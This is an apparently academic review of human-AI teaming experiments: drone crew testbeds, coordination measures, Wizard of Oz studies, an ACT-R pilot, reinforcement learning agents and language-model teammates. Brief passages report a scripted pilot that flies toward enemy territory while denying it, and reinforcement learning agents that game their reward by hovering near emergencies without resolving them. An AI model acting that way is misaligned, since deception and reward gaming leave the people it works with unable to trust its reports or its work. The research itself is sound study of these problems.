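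Because each target yields a score, researchers can follow a crew through a series of targets and ask how stable its coordination is. Coordination is stable in this sense if a disturbance dies away and the crew returns to its usual pattern. One way to measure this is the Lyapunov exponent, written λ, which describes whether two nearly identical states of a system grow apart or together. If they start a small distance d₀ apart, then after n steps the distance is roughly

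d₀ × e^(λn).

With λ = 0.05, a difference grows by about 65% over ten steps, and with λ = −0.05, it shrinks by about 39%. A positive value therefore indicates unstable coordination, and a negative value indicates stable coordination. Cooke reports that Mustafa Demir used this method on kappa scores in a 2017 dissertation.

*Team coordination dynamics* examined crews whose members came back for a second session with either their old partners or new ones. The researchers introduced roadblocks to see how the crews would cope. Crews with new partners had more stable coordination than intact crews. A traditional analysis had not revealed this difference. Crews with more stable coordination also tended to overcome more roadblocks. The researchers concluded that the crews with new partners were more adaptive.

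Stability is only correlated with success, and a stable crew can be one that reliably returns to a bad habit. The method also needs a lot of data. An easy mission has nine targets, so it yields at most nine scores, which is very few for estimating an exponent. Conclusions about a crew's stability are safer if they draw on several missions.

The score also depends on the researchers knowing the right order of events, which they do in the drone task because they designed it. In a job where several orders work equally well, such as searching a building, they would first have to establish which exchanges matter and when each should happen.

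### The learning curve and the length of studies

Crews' scores levelled off after about four missions in the first all-human experiment and again in the group's later ones, and Cooke calls this a robust finding. The group attributes the early improvement to crews learning to get information to the right person at the right time. Basic competence and familiarity with one route don't explain it, because everyone has already passed the individual training and scores hold up when the scenario changes.

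The explanation is plausible but does not fully rule out individual learning. Passing a test after 90 minutes shows that someone can do a job, but people keep getting faster at jobs they can already do. Some of the rise in the team's score may come from a photographer who no longer has to think about shutter speed. The individual scores could help separate individual learning from team learning, although a photographer's score also depends on where the pilot has flown the aircraft.

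The curve makes studies long. Training and four missions take 250 minutes, not counting breaks and questionnaires. In the group's comparison of crews in one room with crews whose members were apart, every crew attended two sessions of about five hours each. Twenty crews of three people therefore spent about 600 person-hours to provide 20 observations of a team. The researchers paid six dollars per person-hour, or about $3,600 in total, not counting bonuses or the experimenters' own time.

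A study that stops after one mission is cheaper, but it measures people who are still learning to work together. If crews with a new kind of teammate score lower than other crews on their first mission, the new teammate may be worse, or people may need longer to get used to it. Researchers need further missions to tell which. When each crew tries two teammates in turn, it will tend to do better with the second, so researchers need to wait for scores to level off or reverse the order for half the crews.

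In the workload experiments, crews flew four easy missions before the hard ones began, so the researchers had less reason to worry that ordinary practice was distorting the effect of the extra targets. Short studies are still appropriate for studying first encounters. For example, a rescuer may first meet a search robot at a collapsed building, with no chance to practice with it beforehand.

Researchers should not apply the figure of four missions to other tasks, or even to other people doing this one. Several of the five expert crews learned faster than the student crews. According to Cooke and colleagues, these crews stood out for their long history of working together over a network, for example in internet video games. Researchers have to measure the learning curve for each new testbed before they can decide how long their experiments should last.

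### Physical, functional and psychological fidelity

Physical fidelity is how closely a testbed looks and feels like the real setting, down to the seats and switches. Functional fidelity is how closely the simulated equipment behaves like the real equipment, such as whether the simulated aircraft takes as long to climb as the real one. Psychological fidelity is how closely the task matches the mental and coordination demands of the job. In the drone task, this means the pilot has to get the same kinds of information from other people as in the real job and act on it under similar pressure.

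Designers of synthetic tasks sacrifice much of the physical resemblance to the job so that they can train participants quickly and control the experiment. The task still needs psychological fidelity, because a result about coordination is of little use if the job requires a different kind of coordination.

Calling a simulator high-fidelity and a synthetic task low-fidelity is therefore misleading unless we say in what respect. A simulator could copy every switch and still leave out the other people an operator has to consult. Cooke and colleagues argue that the right mix of high and low fidelity depends on the research question. Simplified equipment is fine for studying decisions under stress, but a study of why operators make mistakes with a particular console needs that console. If the mistakes happen because two of its buttons look alike, a testbed with different buttons won't reveal the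 problem.

A synthetic task can have both too little experimental control and too little resemblance to the job. Poor psychological fidelity may go unnoticed, while poor physical fidelity is easy to see, because participants can work hard, exchange many messages and find the task absorbing even if its demands differ from those of the real job. A task analysis gives designers good reason to expect the demands to match, but it does not prove that they do.

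The obvious way to test whether the drone task makes the same demands as the real job is to bring in Predator crews, who should then do well at it with little practice. The group wanted such crews for its expert study, but experts are always hard to recruit, and in 2003 the war in Iraq made them even harder to find. One of the best crews the researchers did recruit had extensive experience of internet video games. This may mean that the task rewards coordination over headsets and screens, as it should, or that it resembles a video game more than it resembles flying a Predator. It is impossible to tell which from the scores of five crews.

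### MazeWorld and designing from the measures

Researchers at Iowa State University started with the aspects of teamwork and taskwork they wanted to study, rather than a particular job, when they designed MazeWorld, a virtual testbed with mazes, hidden coins and distinct player roles. As Asiala and colleagues describe it, they first listed those aspects, then chose behaviour that would indicate each one, and only then designed a game that required the behaviour.

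Suppose researchers want to study backup, which is helping an overloaded teammate. They count it as backup when a player stops collecting coins to free a stuck partner. They then build a maze in which someone is bound to get stuck while a partner is near enough to help. Every team faces the same choice, and the software can record what each one does. In a testbed that only imitates a job, an occasion for backup might arise twice for one crew and never for another.

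Cooke's group had more trouble with its measures. In its first two experiments, several measures, including a task questionnaire and a rating of team process, failed to capture what the group intended. It might have avoided some of these problems by defining the behaviour first and building occasions for it into the missions. It later adopted part of this approach by tying some of its process ratings to events that occur in every mission.

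Starting from the measures has a drawback, because designers can plan only for behaviour they already think is important. Cooke's group first concentrated on what team members know, but it also recorded how crews communicated, which allowed it to develop its later view of team cognition as an activity. A game designed only to test knowledge might have left the group with nothing else to examine. It is also harder to argue for the psychological fidelity of a maze than for that of a task based on analysis of a real job, unless the maze's designers can show that the job makes the same demands.

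MazeWorld's developers stopped work before finishing it, and Asiala and colleagues do not explain why. Its approach is reasonable, but there is no completed testbed to judge it by. Designers could combine the two methods by taking the roles and pressures from a real job and then writing scenarios that guarantee an occasion for each behaviour they want to measure.

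## A hidden human in place of the AI

In a synthetic task, a hidden person can play the AI's part if no suitable program exists, or if the researchers need a teammate that fails on cue. This is called the Wizard of Oz method, after the story in which the wizard turns out to be an ordinary man working machinery behind a curtain.

The method began in research on human-computer interaction as a way to simulate systems more intelligent than anyone could yet build, or build at a reasonable cost. Green and Wei-Haas described their experience with it in a 1985 paper on developing user interfaces quickly. Robotics researchers later adopted it, and in 2012 Laurel Riek reviewed 54 of their papers and proposed guidelines for reporting the robot, the participants, the wizard and the experiment in general. Researchers can easily neglect to describe the wizard because they keep that person hidden from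 participants, but readers who don't know what rules the wizard followed can't tell what kind of machine the participants thought they had met.

*WoZ4U* (Rietz, Sutherland and colleagues, 2021) reports figures from Riek's review of how researchers used the method. In 94.4% of the papers, they used it in a clearly specified scenario between people and a robot, but only 24.1% mentioned it as part of an iterative design process. So although Cooke values the method as a way to shape a machine's design, the roboticists in Riek's sample mostly used it to study how people reacted to a given robot. The review covers only robots and is more than a decade old, so practice may have changed.

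### Running the experiment

Participants first hear a cover story. In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues describe a drone experiment in which the researchers told the navigator and the photographer that the pilot was a synthetic agent. The pilot was in fact a human wizard in a different room. The wording of the story matters because people already have ideas about what machines can do. In *Researching interactions between humans and machines*, Greussing, Gaiser and colleagues (2022) warn that calling a system artificial intelligence can raise misleading expectations. They also cite an experiment in which giving a virtual assistant a human name made it more persuasive.

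The wizard follows a script that sets out what the machine says in each situation and, in a team task, when it volunteers information or asks for it. Preset replies make the script easier to follow. Rietz and colleagues built an interface for Pepper, a humanoid robot, that lets the wizard start a phrase, a gesture or both with one button. Research groups had mostly written their own software for each experiment. This interface keeps everything specific to the experiment in a configuration file, which another group with the same robot can load to get the same phrases.

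Researchers can easily limit what the wizard says. The drone wizard used a vocabulary similar to that of a program that had flown the aircraft in an earlier experiment. Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, report that participants had "cheat sheets" with examples of how to write to the pilot. The sheets probably also made it more believable that the pilot was a program, because people don't usually need example phrases to talk to another person.

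Limiting what the wizard knows is harder. An experimenter who has flown the mission many times knows where the targets are and when the next fault is due, but a program would have only its instrument readings and the messages it received. The script therefore has to tie each action to information the program could have received. For example, the wizard should not slow down for a target until the navigator has sent the speed limit.

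Timing can also give the wizard away. People take longer over difficult messages and type more slowly when tired, whereas a program's delays follow a different pattern. Researchers can have software hold every reply for a fixed time or copy the delays of an existing system. This works only if the wizard has the reply ready before it is due, which is another reason to prepare phrases in advance. Robots add a lag between the wizard's command and the movement. Rietz and colleagues mention one attempt to address this lag by using a motion-tracking device that let wizards act as if they were the robot.

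In experiments on failure, the researchers script the errors and their timing. They also give the wizard a clear rule for when to misunderstand, because a cooperative person would otherwise tend to work out what a garbled message meant and act on it.

Afterwards, the researchers need to find out whether participants believed the story. It is best to ask before revealing the truth, starting with an open question such as how they would describe the pilot, because asking whether the pilot was human gives the answer away. The researchers then explain the deception in a debriefing. In the drone experiment, the debriefing came at the end of the second session, one or two weeks after the first, so participants went home between sessions still believing they had flown with a machine.

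### A search robot that tracks what the rescuer knows

In the *Minecraft* search of a collapsed building, the wizard plays the robot inside and varies how the robot explains itself to the rescuer outside. The researchers measure the pair's performance, situation awareness, trust, workload and messages. Cooke presented the design in 2019 without results, but it shows how much the wizard has to do.

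Suppose the robot finds a corridor blocked and goes another way. If it takes no account of the rescuer, it might write, "Path blocked, turning left." A robot that considers the rescuer might instead write, "The corridor between the stairs and the kitchen on your map has collapsed, so I'm going around through the office," which would let the rescuer correct the map at once.

The longer message also contains more facts, so if rescuers do better with it, the reason may be the tailoring or the extra detail. A careful script would give both kinds of message the same length and number of facts, and vary only whether the rescuer already knows those facts. Fixed templates would also help because the wizard knows which kind of explanation is being tested, and might otherwise be a little more helpful when giving the kind the researchers expect to work.

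To tailor a message, the wizard has to keep track of what the rescuer knows, which people do almost without trying. A robot would need a copy of the rescuer's map and some way of working out what is missing from it. Success with a wizard would therefore show that this ability is useful, but not that anyone can build it. A failure might be more informative, because if a person's tailored explanations make no difference to the search, a program's less skillful ones probably won't either.

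### An artificial pilot that fails on schedule

The drone experiment tested crews under "degraded conditions." Each of the 22 crews consisted of the wizard and two of the 44 participants. Every crew flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes. Nothing went wrong on the first. In each later mission, the experimenters injected one display fault and one failure of the artificial pilot, at targets that changed from mission to mission. The attack on the pilot came only once, in the last ten minutes of the final mission.

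| Fault | What went wrong | How the crew could recover | Overcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation failure | A display that the pilot and photographer share failed at a target | Pass the missing information round the crew and take a good photograph in time | 65% |
| Failure of the artificial pilot | The pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what was happening in the crew | Keep sending the pilot the correct information | 64% |
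| Attack on the artificial pilot | The pilot flew towards enemy territory while denying it | Notice, and warn the experimenter playing the intelligence officer | 41% |

Crews had about 400 seconds to deal with a fault, a limit the researchers chose after trial runs. The low figure for the attack represents nine of the 22 crews. Crews met each of the other kinds of fault nine times but had no earlier attack to learn from, so the figure does not show that attacks are inherently harder to handle. The experimenters had also pointed out the forbidden waypoint to the navigators in training, at least a week before, so some navigators may have forgotten it.

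Cooke reports that as the missions went on, crews got better at overcoming display faults but worse at overcoming the pilot's own failures. They may have given up on the pilot and stopped trying to correct it. But one of the three types of pilot failure occurred in missions 2 and 6 but not later, so if that type was the easiest to overcome, the success rate would have fallen anyway.

Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after the fourth and tenth missions. Their average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale. McNeese and colleagues describe the scale inconsistently, with 5 meaning agreement in one passage and disagreement in another. Agreement fits the answers better, because participants averaged 4.18 on wishing for a good way to monitor the pilot and 3.30 on wishing for one to monitor their human teammate. If 5 meant disagreement, they would have wanted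 to monitor their teammate more than a pilot that kept failing.

The fall in trust therefore looks real, but its cause is uncertain because no crew flew without faults. By the first questionnaire, crews had been through three display faults and three pilot failures. By the second, they had been through nine of each and had just experienced an attack in which the pilot gave them false information about where it was going. The accumulated failures, the attack alone or fatigue could explain the drop. It may also have been a sensible response to how the pilot had behaved.

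Demir and colleagues analysed the same questionnaires and found that the two participants' willingness to be vulnerable to each other did not change between sessions. Trust in the pilot was related to recovery from the pilot's failures, but not reliably to recovery from display faults. This makes sense, since crews had to keep writing to the pilot to correct it. But trust accounted for only 12% of the variation in recovery. The researchers also treated answers from crewmates, and from the same person in both sessions, as independent, which makes the relationship look more certain than it is.

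It is even less clear whether better crews trust the pilot more. McNeese and colleagues divided the crews into low, medium and high performers and found that the low performers trusted the pilot less. They left out two crews that had scored well but overcome few faults, and they acknowledge that poor performance could lower trust just as easily as low trust could harm performance. Demir and colleagues cite an analysis by Grimm and others in which trust stayed about the same in low-performing teams and fell in high-performing ones. McNeese and colleagues found no such difference in how trust changed.

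Cooke's group also used a hidden person as the AI in later work. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues tested two kinds of training for degraded conditions, using 30 teams. One aimed to improve communication and the other to help people trust the machine as much as was warranted. Bhatti, Demir and colleagues examined how trust relates to sharing information before anyone asks for it.

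### The effect of believing that a partner is a machine

All the drone crews heard the same cover story, so the experiment cannot show how they would have treated the pilot if they had thought it was human. Their reactions may have depended on what the pilot did, what they believed it was, or both. To separate these influences, researchers have to keep one fixed while changing the other.

In *The impact of perceived human and computer interaction on collaborative learning*, Crompton, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) varied whether participants believed their partner was a person or a computer, while keeping the partner's words the same. They used the Map Task, in which one person describes a route and the other draws it on a map. The 24 participants, aged 66 to 79, drew one route three times with "Rosie", supposedly a research assistant in the next room, and another route three times with a supposed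 computer system. In both cases an experimenter chose prepared replies with keystrokes. The directions left out essential details, such as whether to pass above or below a landmark, to encourage participants to ask questions.

The time participants took and the number of times they spoke did not differ significantly between the two partners. But they remembered Rosie's route better, by about 3 points out of 36. The gap was similar whether they redrew the route immediately, an hour later or a week later. They also rated the quality of Rosie's descriptions higher, at an average of 6.67 out of 7 compared with 5.33 for the computer's, although the content was identical.

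Belief may not be the whole explanation, because the voices differed too. Rosie's voice was a recording of a Scottish woman, while the computer used synthetic speech, which can be harder to remember. Crompton and colleagues point out that an earlier study with the same speech software found no difference in memory for the names of medicines. This makes the voice a less likely cause but does not rule it out. A fuller experiment would pair each voice with each story about who was speaking. Typed messages could also avoid the problem. The drone task would suit such a test well, because researchers could tell half the crews that the pilot was a person and change nothing else.

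It is also uncertain how similarly participants behaved during the task. On average, they spoke about two fewer times per trial with the computer, with a 95% confidence interval from about four fewer to almost no difference. With only 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest tendency to ask a machine fewer questions, which would matter in a team that depends on them.

None of the participants said they had realised that Rosie was not a research assistant. However, the experimenters asked only after revealing the truth, when some might not have wanted to admit doubting it. In pilot tests with younger people, no one believed in Rosie. They recognised that a computer was playing recordings. A cover story that works on one group can fail on another, so researchers have to test it on the kind of people they plan to study.

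The participants knew the truth before they took the one-week memory test. If belief caused the difference, it must have done so while they were learning the route, perhaps because they paid closer attention to a person. This suggests the cover story is part of what an experiment tests. Researchers could avoid the deception by telling participants that a colleague was playing the AI, but they might then measure a different reaction.

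### A human coach as an AI that would not date

A related experiment, *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches* (Barger, 2025), compared human coaching with coaching that clients believed came from an AI. Professional coaches played the AI, speaking through an animated avatar. Barger used human coaches because AI was changing from month to month and she did not want to build a coach that would soon be out of date. The sessions ran between March and June 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

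The 52 clients were graduate students, each with a personal goal. Barger randomly assigned half to the supposed AI and half to a human coach, and each client had a one-hour session. She then measured their working alliance, which is the bond between client and coach and their agreement on goals and tasks. She had expected the human coaches to do better. Both groups reported moderately high alliances, with no significant difference between them.

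The coaches did not know when they were playing the AI. This is a good safeguard because a wizard who knows may unintentionally become stiffer or friendlier. It would not work in the drone experiment, where the wizard had to know the part to follow the script. The coaches used their ordinary skills, so the supposed AI had an expert's understanding of people. Barger intended this, because she was testing whether clients would think less of a coach for being an AI if it coached as well as a person. She found no sign that they would, but with 26 people in each group she could have missed a moderate difference. All the clients had also chosen to have coaching before, so they may have been readier than most people to bond with any coach.

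The coaching should date slowly, because an expert's way of running a session does not depend on the latest software, but clients' beliefs about AI can change much faster. Barger acknowledges that the publicity around AI in 2023 probably influenced her participants, and people who have used AI daily for several years may respond differently to the same avatar. Researchers could now repeat the experiment with a third group coached by a real conversational program. If clients rated the program much lower than the disguised coaches, the difference would show how much the use of human coaches had inflated the ratings of AI coaching.

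### Where the imitation fails

The argument for studying teams before the AI exists requires a stand-in that can show how the AI will behave, and critics doubt that a person can do this. Greussing and colleagues cite a description of the robot controlled by the hidden human, or "wizard", as a "mechanical puppet" through which two people are really talking to each other.

A wizard understands more than a program might, and restricting the wizard's vocabulary only hides this. Suppose the navigator types "same as the last one, but 200 feet higher". A wizard with only ten permitted replies still knows what altitude to fly at, whereas a program might not. Researchers can reduce this problem by having software reject any message that is not in an approved form before it reaches the wizard. For robots, Greussing and colleagues pass on a recommendation to combine the wizard's control with functions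 that the robot performs by itself. Both remedies replace part of the wizard's role with real software, so they are available only when that software exists, and the problem remains in open conversation with an imagined future AI.

Scripts deal much better with variation between sessions. The Map Task wizard chose from a fixed set of recordings, so every participant heard the same words in the same tone. The drone wizard had a harder job, imitating a machine by typing for 220 missions (22 crews flying ten each), or up to 147 hours. Nobody types exactly the same way for that long, but researchers can check the message logs to see whether the wizard's timing and wording drifted between the early crews and the late ones. Consistency is harder to maintain with robots because speech and movement may need separate operators, who then have to stay coordinated.

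Tight control makes the interaction less authentic, according to Greussing and colleagues. When Map Task participants asked something the script did not cover, the partner answered that it did not have the information. An older automated telephone system might well have replied the same way, but a modern language model would usually attempt an answer, which would sometimes be wrong.

The most serious objection is that a wizard doesn't make the mistakes a real program would. A wizard's unplanned errors are human ones, such as a typing slip or an overlooked message, and the planned ones come from somebody's idea of how machines fail. The drone experiment had the best available remedy, a real program to imitate. That program had been poor at anticipating its teammates' needs, and the script included that fault. But the wizard's failures began and ended on schedule, whereas a real program might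 misread the same phrase every time, and the crew could learn to avoid it. The 64% recovery rate therefore shows how crews handled these particular faults and may be a poor guide to how often they would recover from a real program's failures.

The premise is weakest for understanding and error, where a person differs most from a program.

Deception raises an ethical objection that would remain even if the imitation were perfect. Debriefing corrects participants' false beliefs, including any exaggerated idea of what AI can do, but it comes too late for them to refuse to take part. In the coaching study, clients discussed their personal goals with a stranger they believed was a program. Barger cites a healthcare study in which people disclosed more and felt less judged when they believed that a virtual interviewer was controlled by an AI rather than a person. Some of the coaching clients may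 likewise have told the avatar things they would have kept from a human coach. Researchers can offer to delete the recording after the debriefing, but the coach will already have heard the conversation.

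## Working programs as teammates

A working program makes its own mistakes, so researchers don't have to guess them in advance. The program that flew the simulated drone was an early example, built from rules that imitate human thinking. Later agents learned by trial and error, and a language model can now fill the same role. A recurring problem is that these programs can do well with artificial partners but worse with people.

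### A pilot that imitates human thinking

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory wrote the drone pilot in ACT-R, a software framework for modelling human thought. Psychologists have developed ACT-R over several decades, and its models reproduce details of human behaviour, such as how people retrieve memories and acquire skills.

An ACT-R model contains a store of facts and a set of rules, called productions, that each link a situation to an action. A hypothetical rule for a pilot would be to reduce speed if the aircraft is flying faster than the navigator's limit. Separate modules handle vision, movement and memory. Cooke says the drone pilot has 2,459 rules and 57,949 stored items, and calls it the largest model built in ACT-R.

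Myers (2016) describes the pilot's five components in *Maintaining Team Training Efficacy with Autonomous Synthetic Teammates*. One analyses incoming messages, one keeps track of the situation, one operates the controls, and the other two decide what to say and put it into words. Most of the components share a set of rules and have to take turns using it, so the pilot cannot adjust the controls while it is reading a message. Only the component that tracks the situation can run without waiting its turn.

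The program imitates human thinking in great detail. To choose the next waypoint, a pilot steps forwards or backwards through an alphabetical list of 109 names. Suppose the screen shows BEP and the next waypoint is BEO. The program compares the names letter by letter until it reaches P and O. An ordinary program would compare these instantly, but this one has to recall the order of the alphabet from memory. The developers stored the letters there in six groups that follow the phrasing of the alphabet song. The program retrieves the relevant groups, finds that O comes before P, and steps backwards. It also takes a realistic amount of time to move the mouse.

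Myers gives two reasons for these limits. The developers assumed that human constraints would make the program handle language more like a person. They also wanted it to stand in for missing people in team training, and a trainee who practises with a perfect partner will expect perfection on the job. The limits suit training, but they make the program a doubtful preview of future AI, which nobody is likely to slow down deliberately.

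### How the pilot performed with people

Cooke and colleagues tested the program with 30 crews. The pilot was the program in ten crews, a novice in another ten, and the experimenter, following a coordination script, in the other ten. The 70 participants were students, and each crew flew five missions in a single seven-hour session. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) describes the same three groups and reports the same main results. The averages below come from Cooke and colleagues.

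| Measure | Program as pilot | Novice as pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's individual score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of team process (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| General status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Crews with the program scored 44 points more on average than crews with a novice pilot, but scores varied so much within each group that this difference could easily be due to chance.

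The program was clearly a worse pilot than the novices. Its individual scores also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 289 points compared with 95 for the novices. A pilot's individual score falls when the pilot strays off course, visits waypoints in the wrong order or leaves warnings unattended. A crew can still take good photographs despite these errors, which may be why the team scores did not suffer.

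Before the experiment, the program averaged 889 points in 120 test runs with simple artificial partners, which would have made it seem an excellent pilot. That score is better than the average experimenter's and far better than the 608 the program averaged with people. Technical faults may explain some of the drop, but simple artificial partners probably also send messages in a more predictable form than people do.

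In four of the 50 missions, the program stopped interacting with its crew, even when people wrote to it clearly and on time. The researchers treated those scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. This is reasonable for measuring how well a crew does when the program works. But a real crew would have lost the mission, so the team score in the table makes the program look better than it was.

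The messages show where coordination was weak. In crews with a novice pilot, questions about one another's status fell from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the fifth, as one would expect if people were learning to send information before anyone asked. In crews with the program, these questions barely changed, going from 5.5 to 5.8. Cooke and colleagues conclude that these crews relied more on requesting information than on volunteering it. The counts only partly support this conclusion, because although these crews volunteered less and repeated more requests, they also asked fewer questions than the novices' crews. They seem to have communicated less altogether.

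The way people had to write may explain some of this. The program had trouble with the variety of ordinary messages, so the researchers gave participants templates. A navigator was supposed to give the waypoint's name, type, speed and altitude restrictions, and radius in a single message written in complete sentences. The instructions warned against abbreviations such as "A=50-200", because A could mean airspeed or altitude, and against misspellings such as "haere" for the waypoint H-area, which the pilot would probably not recognise. Full sentences take longer to type, which could slow a crew down even if its pilot coordinated perfectly.

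Cooke also reports how stable each crew's coordination was, measured with the Lyapunov exponent. Crews with the program were the most stable, but the experimenter's crews were the most successful. Cooke describes a "sweet spot" between too little stability and too much. A crew whose pilot handles every target the same way may be stable because it is rigid. The results for roadblocks, the unexpected changes during a mission, fit this explanation. The odds of overcoming a roadblock were about four times as high for the experimenter's crews as for the novices' crews. Crews with the program overcame the fewest, though the difference from the novices' crews could be due to chance.

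People might also treat a pilot differently just because they believe it is a program. Cooke's group had tested this in an earlier drone experiment by telling half the crews that their human pilot was synthetic. In those crews, the other members made more suggestions, reported a lower workload in later missions and liked the pilot more. Their coordination did not differ reliably from that of crews who knew the pilot was a person. Belief alone is therefore less likely to have caused the poor coordination with the real program, although the experiment could have missed a small effect.

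Myers concludes that the program can replace a person in training without making the training less effective, because it did not lower the scores of its human teammates. But trainees can score well and still pick up bad habits. The National Academies note that people became less forthcoming as they worked with the program, and volunteering information is one of the main skills such training should teach. A better test would move trainees to all-human crews afterwards and compare them with people who had trained only with other people.

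### Emergency crews trained by trial and error

The developers of the drone pilot had to write its rules. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually adjusts to increase that reward. In *Designing Human-Autonomy Teaming Experiments Through Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Schelble, Canonico and colleagues used this method to create teammates for NeoCITIES, a simulation of emergencies in a fictional college town. Three players control the police, the fire service and a hazardous-materials team, and decide where to send scarce resources as new emergencies appear.

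Researchers had long used NeoCITIES with all-human teams. To train agents, Schelble and colleagues wrote a mathematical copy of the game. At each step, the agent receives a 50 by 50 grid of numbers that describes the emergencies, their locations and the available resources. It chooses which resource to send to which emergency, and the software carries out the choice and calculates a reward based on how much closer resources have come to the emergencies that need them.

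Three agents, one in each role, learned together over 200,000 iterations, which takes several days on an ordinary laptop. The researchers saved a copy every 5,000 iterations, so a full run yields 40 copies at different stages of learning. An experimenter could use an early copy as a weak teammate and a late copy as a strong one, although an agent with little training may fail in ways that no human beginner would.

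In early versions, the agents kept resources close to an emergency without dealing with it, because this earned more reward than resolving it. The researchers fixed this by adding a special reward for completing an emergency. They also warn that an agent that finds only penalties may learn to end the game as quickly as possible. A person playing alongside either agent might think it was lazy or broken, even though it was doing what its reward encouraged.

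The researchers also redesigned the screen for human players to include a map, because the agents receive the location of everything at once. Without the map, human-AI teams and all-human teams would have had different information, and any difference in their results would have been hard to interpret.

Schelble and colleagues describe how to build such a testbed but do not report an experiment with people. Their agents trained only with other agents, and the researchers suggest adding recorded human games to the training. The agents can only send resources, so they cannot answer a person's questions in the chat window. Researchers could use them to study how people adapt to a partner's actions, but not how a team passes information.

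### The Overcooked kitchen

Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the cooking game, shows why an agent's training partners matter. Carroll and colleagues introduced it in 2019 in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two players put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Both receive the same reward for each soup, so neither can gain at the other's expense. The five kitchens require different kinds of coordination.

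| Kitchen | What the players have to do |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoid bumping into each other in a small space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each do the part of the job that is quicker from their own side |
| Coordination Ring | Move around a narrow loop without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Pass ingredients and dishes across a counter, because neither can make soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Discover that passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them around it |

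Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play, in which each agent practised with a copy of itself. These agents scored well with their copies but much worse with people. In a competitive game such as chess, an agent that expects perfect play is fairly safe, because a weaker opponent only makes the game easier. But in a cooperative game, the agent depends on its partner to do what it expects. For example, if an agent and its copy have learned to walk clockwise around the Coordination Ring, the agent may never have learned to step back when it meets a person walking the other way.

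The researchers then recorded pairs of people playing and trained a program to imitate them. New agents that practised with this imitation did better overall with real people than agents that practised with copies of themselves. The method needs recordings of the right people doing the right task, which is a serious limitation for a job that nobody does yet.

Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, describe a similar experience with a self-play agent in Overcooked-AI. It behaved so rigidly that people spent their time avoiding collisions instead of working out a strategy with it. They also argue that when people and trained agents have succeeded together in the game Capture the Flag, it was often because the people did all the adapting, which a team score would not show. The drone crews who wrote in templates were also adapting to a program that could not adapt to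 them.

### Language models as teammates

A language model can read and write ordinary messages about a task that nobody trained it for. To use one as the drone pilot, researchers would have software describe the instruments, the waypoints and the recent messages in text. The model would choose a control setting or write a message, and the software would apply the setting or send the message. An autopilot could hold the altitude between replies so that a slow one did not send the aircraft off course. The crew would probably no longer need templates, since current models handle abbreviations and misspellings well.

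Researchers could also change how a language model pilot works with others by changing its instructions. This would let them separate coordination from piloting skill, which the original drone experiment could not do. For example, they could tell the pilot in half the crews to volunteer information and the pilot in the other half to wait for questions. The model's flying skill would be the same in both groups, so a difference in scores would be much easier to attribute to coordination. Researchers would still have to check the message logs, because a model does not always follow its instructions.

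A fluent reply may hide a misunderstanding that a clumsy one might have revealed, so the navigator may not notice it until the aircraft reaches the wrong place. Researchers should therefore measure how long a crew takes to notice an error as well as how many errors the model makes.

Many researchers also rely on a hosted model, which runs on a company's computers and is used over the internet. Between studies, the company may update or withdraw the model, or change the instructions and filters around it. The rules of the ACT-R pilot stay the same until somebody edits them, but a hosted model may behave differently in October than it did in March, even under the same name. If a laboratory tests crews without special training in March and crews with it in October, it cannot tell whether the training or a change to the model caused any difference between them.

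Randomly mixing the two kinds of crew throughout the study would prevent this error, but it would not help another laboratory repeat the experiment a year later. To make the experiment repeatable, researchers can ask for a fixed version of the model, if the company offers one, or download an open model and run it themselves. They can also send the model the same test messages before every session to see whether its replies have changed. Laboratories need to track software changes and their effects on people, as the National Academies recommend for AI systems already in service.

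Justus and Baber used open models in their own experiments, partly so that others could reproduce the results. They also set the models' temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, to zero, so the same input should produce almost the same output. The AI teammate still behaves differently with each crew, because people write different messages and the conversations soon diverge. Saved models also become outdated, so researchers must choose between repeating an old experiment exactly and studying the AI that people now use.

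### Language models in place of participants

Some researchers use language models to simulate the human members of a team. These experiments have no human participants, so they cannot directly show how people react to an artificial teammate. Their value depends on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones.

Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents*, tested this with VirT-Lab, a system in which language models move around a two-dimensional map, talk and carry out tasks. They compared its simulated teams with real three-person teams that had searched for victims in *Minecraft*. One member of each team carried victims to a hospital, another stabilised those in a critical condition, and the third cleared obstacles. The researchers ran 20 simulations of a search for 35 victims, half with team members who had high trust in one another and half with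 members who had low trust.

Afterwards, the simulated members answered a version of the real participants' questionnaire. They rated their teams lower than the real participants had on all six aspects of teamwork, with the largest gaps in coordination and leadership. The gap was smallest for trust, but the researchers had set the trust levels themselves, so that result is weak evidence of realism. It is also unclear what a language model's rating of its own team measures. The simulations used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models might produce different answers.

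A second test removed the simulated members' ability to communicate. The teams still rescued all 35 victims, taking an average of 718 steps compared with 731 when they could communicate. With only three runs of each kind, this is no real difference. Removing their memory raised the average to 1,062 steps, probably because they searched the same places again. Almutairi and colleagues suggest that communication was not critical in such a simple search. The 731-step average is the same as their result for five agents who all had the job of carrying victims. If the test used those teams, the members barely depended on one another, and losing communication would have made little difference.

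Justus and Baber compared language models with people making individual decisions. In their game, a player can hunt a stag, which earns five points if a partner joins in, or catch a hare alone for one point. The models chose what to hunt in 15 situations that 30 people and two expert judges had already faced. The researchers gave the models the distances to the animals, so the models did not have to interpret a picture.

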